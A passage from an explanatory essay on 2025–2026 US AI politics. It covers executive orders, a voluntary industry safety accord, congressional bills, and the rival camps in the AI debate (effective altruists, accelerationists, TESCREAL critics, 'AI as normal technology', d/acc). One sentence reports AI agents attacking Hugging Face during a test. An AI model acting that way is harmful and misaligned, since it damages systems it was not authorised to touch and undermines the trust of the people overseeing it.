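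Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by decree, so the order relied on pressure:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list state laws it considered too burdensome.
- States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
- White House advisers were to draft a national law for Congress, which would leave states free to act on some subjects, such as child safety.

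The order didn't stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act later that month, or Illinois's governor from signing SB 315 in July. It may have discouraged other states from passing laws, but that effect is hard to measure because nobody keeps a list of the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

In his spring 2026 essay *Failing the Future*, the writer Anton Leicht called the result a draw, with no ban on state laws but no substantial federal regulation either. He sympathizes with accelerationists but thinks they were wrong to ask for "empty" pre-emption, which would remove state rules without replacing them. Because they opposed regulation altogether, they had little say in what it should look like. He argued that when voters demand rules, politicians will use whatever proposals other people have already written.

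### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, about two weeks after the hoax posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. Its commitments are voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

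On December 3 the White House added deadlines. According to Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

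This is very different from calling the danger a hoax. Opponents of California's SB 1047 fought its requirement for outside audits, among other provisions, and Illinois won't require such audits until 2028. The administration has also used compulsory powers when it wanted to, as with the export controls on Anthropic's models.

However, the administration has consistently opposed laws that would require companies to accept safety checks they don't want. A company that breaks the accord may anger the president but faces no fine under it. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can also look for lenient ones. The accord most resembles the voluntary promises AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, before Biden's order made some reporting mandatory.

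Some Republicans want to go further than the accord. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026), Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, urged the party to write it into law. Whether that would make AI safer depends partly on whether the law overrides state laws. A federal law with weak audits would add a safeguard if it left state laws in place, but it could reduce safety if it cancelled Illinois's stronger audits.

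### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have introduced bills that would take AI policy in very different directions:

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of the most powerful models take part in a federal testing program before release.
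- The SANDBOX Act, from Senator Ted Cruz, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules.

In November 2026, the magazine Reason argued that the Sanders bill's definitions are broad enough to criminalize AI that already exists. That is a serious problem because the ban is meant to stop AI that nobody has built yet. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

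Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in early January will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers, but they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each to override his veto. Most bills will also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A testing law with Republican support is therefore more likely to pass than a ban, and pre-emption on the industry's terms looks harder to pass than it was in 2025.

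### Martyrs or warnings?

Leicht warned before the New York primary that Leading the Future was funding "an incubator for pro-regulation martyrs". Bores had sponsored a moderate law that many in the industry could accept. The attacks brought him name recognition and donations, and other politicians might conclude that fighting the industry was a quick way to get both.

Leading the Future was counting on the opposite effect. Most legislators don't care deeply about AI, so even a small chance of facing millions of dollars in attack ads might make them work on something else. The ads don't have to cause the target's defeat, as long as other legislators believe they did. Leicht thought the plan would fail on this point, because if Bores lost, people would argue endlessly about why, and a disputed defeat wouldn't frighten many politicians.

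He was mostly right about Bores. There were other explanations for the result, and the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco that November with Public First's support. Fairshake's example is also less frightening now, because Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate despite the $64 million the crypto industry spent to stop him.

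But making Bores a martyr does little to pass laws, since he won't be in Congress to vote for them. His case may also lead other legislators to expect too much help if they are attacked. A defense like his costs about $15 million, so all the money that pro-regulation groups spent in 2026 would have paid for only three. Leading the Future has $20 million left, enough for two more attacks as large as the one on him. A little-known state legislator who sponsors an AI bill can't count on getting Public First's attention.

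The November results are also a weak test of whether the threat works, because so many Republicans were going to lose anyway. Primaries are a better test, since both candidates belong to the same party and voters often know little about either. According to White, crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million, or 64%, backed winners. PaidForPolitics puts the share for all outside money in primaries at 54%. The difference is modest, and some of it may come from choosing candidates who were already ahead. But for a legislator in a safe seat, the primary is the only election that matters, and even a modest chance of losing it could be reason enough to avoid working on AI.

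## Are there only two camps?

A legislator who takes up an AI bill will hear from many people who are neither effective altruists nor accelerationists. Some think both movements are arguing about the wrong dangers. Others want AI restrained but don't trust effective altruists to do it.

### Critics of present harms

Many researchers care most about the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, surveillance, and low pay for the people who label training data. One of the best known is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020 and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). These critics think the root of the problem is social. In their view, better algorithms won't be enough because companies and governments use AI on people who have little power to object.

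Researchers who focus on AI's existing harms have clashed for years with people who fear extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, angered researchers who thought it put speculative risks ahead of existing harms. These critics say that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people who need help now. The other side replies that it is futile to fix bias while ignoring uncontrollable AI.

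The complaint that extinction risk draws attention away from present harms is stronger than the complaint that it draws money away. A legislative committee has time for only a few AI hearings a year, so a hearing on extinction can displace one on biased hiring software. But a donor who funds AI safety because they fear a catastrophe wouldn't necessarily pay for research on hiring software if that fear went away.

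### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, argue that the people racing to build AGI and many of those warning about it share one family of beliefs. They call it TESCREAL, after seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism favors using technology to give people longer lives and new abilities.
- Extropianism and cosmism look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds.
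- Singularitarianism expects people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Rationalism is a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason.
- Effective altruism and longtermism supply the last three letters.

Gebru and Torres coined the word "TESCREAL" while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal. The paper traces that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

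Some of the historical links are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. E/acc's founding text uses a theorem that Beff borrowed from Ronald Fisher, who published it in a book that ended with chapters arguing for eugenic policies. But Fisher's arithmetic is correct regardless of his views on eugenics, and people can fear AI without having heard of Huxley.

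In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of these beliefs as accepting the rest. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to settle space or become posthuman. Torres also relies on disturbing thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain deaths of many people. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every kind discuss such cases, and that Torres has found little evidence of effective altruists acting on them.

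Torres mainly worries that longtermists will sacrifice living people for an imagined paradise. Brennan points out that the large EA funders also pay for work that helps people now, and that longtermists who put AI ahead of climate change disagree with Torres mainly about the facts, not about future generations.

The TESCREAL thesis works better as history than as a guide to what people believe. Landau-Taylor's account of how warnings about superintelligence drew founders and investors into building it gives the thesis some support. But a company doesn't need an ideology to want AGI, because a system that could do most office work would be worth a fortune to its owners.

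### Do the two movements share premises?

Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen, who thinks delay kills people, in the TESCREAL group. Brennan accepts a limited version of this thesis, finding that the two men's disagreement rests on shared assumptions that human minds aren't unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI will do much to determine it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting.

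| Question | Longtermist effective altruists | Effective accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI transform the world? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the far future matter? | Yes, because so many people could live in it | Yes, because civilization could grow so much |
| Can technology end scarcity? | Yes, if humanity survives | Yes, if nobody holds it back |
| What makes a future good? | Mostly the well-being of those living in it | Growth, which Verdon would measure by energy use |
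| Is extinction likely enough to justify delay? | Often yes | No |
| Can people correct their mistakes with AI as they go? | Not all of them | Mostly |
| What should steer AI? | Safety research and, for many, government rules | Markets |

The two movements do agree in the first three rows, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Almost everyone in the debate, including Sacks, thinks AI will change the world, so sharing that belief doesn't make the two movements closely related. The far future matters to only some members of each movement, since many effective altruists work on poverty and Andreessen bases his case mostly on prosperity.

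The promise of abundance is more distinctive, and some people who share EA's fears reject it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) comes from the "post-growth" school, which opposes the pursuit of GDP growth in wealthy countries. The paper takes the risk of extinction seriously, but blames it on an economy that pursues endless growth and predicts that AI built in that economy will pursue growth too. It criticizes accelerationists for wanting to manage a 21st-century technology with 18th-century free markets, and proposes treating AI as a commons and favoring tools over autonomous agents. The argument is weakest where it infers the AI's goals from the economy's, because developers choose what to reward in training, although competition affects their choices.

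People also divide differently over whether humanity's successors should be human. Beff had no particular allegiance to biological life, while Andreessen wanted a machine that serves people. On the other side, Williams thinks effective altruists are too willing to hand the future to AI. Dan Hendrycks, also writing in AI Frontiers, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. An accelerationist and a utilitarian safety researcher could therefore agree that it is acceptable for machines to replace us, and people in their own movements would oppose them both.

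### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

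They argue that however fast researchers invent AI methods, each step toward widespread use takes time. Companies must turn the methods into products, people must learn to use the products, and organizations must rearrange their work around them. Factories waited nearly forty years after Edison's first power station for large gains in productivity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of total work hours.

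Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They want early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better defenses against hackers. They oppose "nonproliferation", or restricting who can have powerful AI, because one leaked model could defeat it. They also reject the kind of calculation that Bostrom and Jones made, since nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. And they think a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable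 people can reject.

AI Futures Project, which published the scenario "AI 2027", disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor most about self-improvement. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself until it can do the things Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. They replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that an AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. A new drug would still need trials, for example. They also thought in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI. That judgment now looks wrong, since Amodei wrote a year later that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. But their main argument doesn't depend on it.

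Their prediction about forecasting is easier to check. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on a broader set of questions. The prediction has held so far, but the professionals led by 20 points in spring 2025.

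Slow adoption is a better reason to expect gradual job market change than to expect safety. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital doesn't have to wait for the hospital to reorganize. They also think risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Rules that apply only after release would come too late for such a case.

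### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, offers an alternative he calls d/acc. In *My techno-optimism*, a reply to Andreessen's manifesto published a month later, Buterin (2023) shares the manifesto's enthusiasm for technology but argues that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead in the right direction. In his view, opponents of technology see safety behind us and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind us and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind us and several paths ahead, some good and some bad.

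In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expands the name to "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He proposes speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. Vaccines and air filters are clear examples. AI that finds software flaws is harder to classify, because it helps both engineers who repair flaws and attackers who exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to gain more, since they know their own systems better. This is more likely to be true of a bank with a large security team than of a school that updates its computers once a year.

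Buterin would first make users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. If he became convinced that this wasn't enough, he would add "a global ‘soft pause’ button on industrial-scale hardware", as Bitcoinist quotes him. The most powerful AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running, and withholding that approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to shut down only a rival's chips. This partly answers Verdon's fear that controlling AI means handing power to a world government. But the pause would work only if every major chipmaker took part, including China's.

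Buterin is hard to assign to either camp because he agrees with Verdon about the danger of concentrated power and with many effective altruists about the danger of speed. He thanked both Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety, and Sriram Krishnan, who later promoted market share from the White House, for comments on his first essay. In April 2026 he debated Verdon about whether anyone can or should steer AI, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). That November, *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported that he supported slowing the race to build data centers. A month later he answered Scott Alexander by criticizing "Plan C", under which a supposedly safe company would seek a decisive lead. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he wants open models, widely distributed defenses and international oversight.

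### Is EA too close to the companies?

Sacks thinks effective altruists want to strangle the AI industry, but critics who want the industry restrained often complain that effective altruism (EA) is part of that industry. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned that its share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars. Williams thinks "humanists" should lead the opposition to AI companies, rather than effective altruists.

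The White House memo about EA relied on the same ties between Anthropic and the movement. Those ties alone don't establish whether EA restrains Anthropic or protects it. How EA-backed groups act when a rule would hurt the company is better evidence. Despite those ties, in 2024 the political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking for a weaker bill. But Anthropic's shares are worth far more now, and EA's donors and grantees have more to lose from a strict law.

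Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains more broadly, from the left, that the movement claims to care about distant strangers but increasingly gives its money to other effective altruists. Paying an effective altruist's salary can still help strangers if the research makes AI safer. But nobody can count averted catastrophes the way a charity counts malaria nets, so there is little to correct a funder that favors like-minded people.

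### How scholars have studied the debate

Bristow and colleagues challenged the idea that everyone who works on making AI responsible belongs to one of two groups. They used papers, open letters and social media posts to describe a stereotype of each group, which they named "Ethics" and "Alignment". They compared these stereotypes with what people actually argue. The groups have different academic cultures and disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is and whose interests come first. But both think technology companies neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same policies. People also divide along other lines, such as whether open models are dangerous.

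Bristow and colleagues worry that sorting people into two blocs will leave fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for an idea persuades others because it is unexpected. Steve Bannon, who supports AI regulation, is an example. Their study is an argued review, not a survey, so it can't show how many people hold mixed views. Both of its stereotypes describe people who want to reduce AI's harms, so the divide it discusses is different from the one between EA and e/acc.

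*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) does include accelerationists in its comparison of three texts: Andreessen's manifesto, DAIR's research philosophy, and "The Problem" by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the race to superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined how each text describes the desired future, the winners and losers, the role of science, and how much control people have. They concluded that each text treats the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt its remedy. MIRI expects extinction, Andreessen expects abundance if markets are free, and DAIR expects deeper inequality.

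That is a useful warning about rhetoric, but "determinism" may be the wrong word, since a doctor who says that an infection will spread without antibiotics isn't a determinist. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the three groups in advance and read one text from each, so their study can't show how many camps there are. They call it a snapshot and leave open how these ideas reach policymakers. MIRI's text is also a poor guide to effective altruists who want only testing. The number of camps depends on the question, too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also counts three, but it sorts them by how they expect AI to develop.

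A third study, Pérez-Urbina's *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), examined 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina was looking for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, and labeled individual sentences for or against that outlook. A sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to everyone would count in favor. He then gave each text two scores. The adherence score is the points in favor minus the points against, and the balance score is the smaller total as a percentage of the larger. A text with 30 points in favor and 6 against would score 24 for adherence and 20% for balance, while one with 30 and 27 would score 3 and 90%. The adherence score alone would not show that the second text contains many points on both sides.

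The executives held a wide range of views. After ChatGPT's release, their texts became more polarized and, on the whole, more trusting of technology. Many acknowledged a risk and then proposed more technology as the solution. Pérez-Urbina also notes that longtermism can be a reason to fear AGI or a reason to build it. But 14 texts are very few for measuring a trend over eight years, and a different reader might label the sentences differently. Pérez-Urbina describes the scores as rough guides, not measures of what the executives believe, and doesn't claim to show what effect their words had.

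### Who would support mandatory testing?

If Congress considered a law requiring outsiders to test every frontier model before release, support would depend on what happened after the test. Some entries below are inferences from people's stated principles, because not everyone has commented on such a law.

| Position | Required tests with published results | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|
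| E/acc | Against | Against |
| Officials who want market share | Prefer voluntary audits | Against, except for national security |
| Cautious effective altruists | For | Mostly for |
| Critics of present harms | For, if tests cover bias and surveillance | Probably for |
| AI as normal technology | Probably for | Against |
| Defensive acceleration | Probably for | Would try liability first |
| Critics of EA's ties to industry | For, with independent testers | For, and many want more |

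Kapoor and Narayanan would probably fall in different columns on different policies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they list auditing and transparency among the policies that people with opposite views of AI can support. They consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They are much more suspicious of rules that act before any harm is evident, burden toolmakers because of what criminals might do, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. An act of Congress would avoid the last problem, but a power to block releases would amount to licensing, which they expect to grow with each new model.

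Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can write safety protocols for those. A drug regulator tests a medicine against a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses, so passing a test can't show that it is safe for all of them. Testers can still check for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps people break into hospital computers or rejects qualified job applicants because of their race. The choice of dangers would determine whether critics of present harms thought the law addressed their concerns.

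The alliances would change again if the law restricted open-weight models. Verdon, Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor all see open models as protection against concentrated power, while many cautious effective altruists worry that nobody could recall a dangerous one after its release. If Congress let the companies choose their own testers, Torres and Sacks might both object that the testers were too close to effective altruism, although Torres would want stricter tests and Sacks would want fewer.
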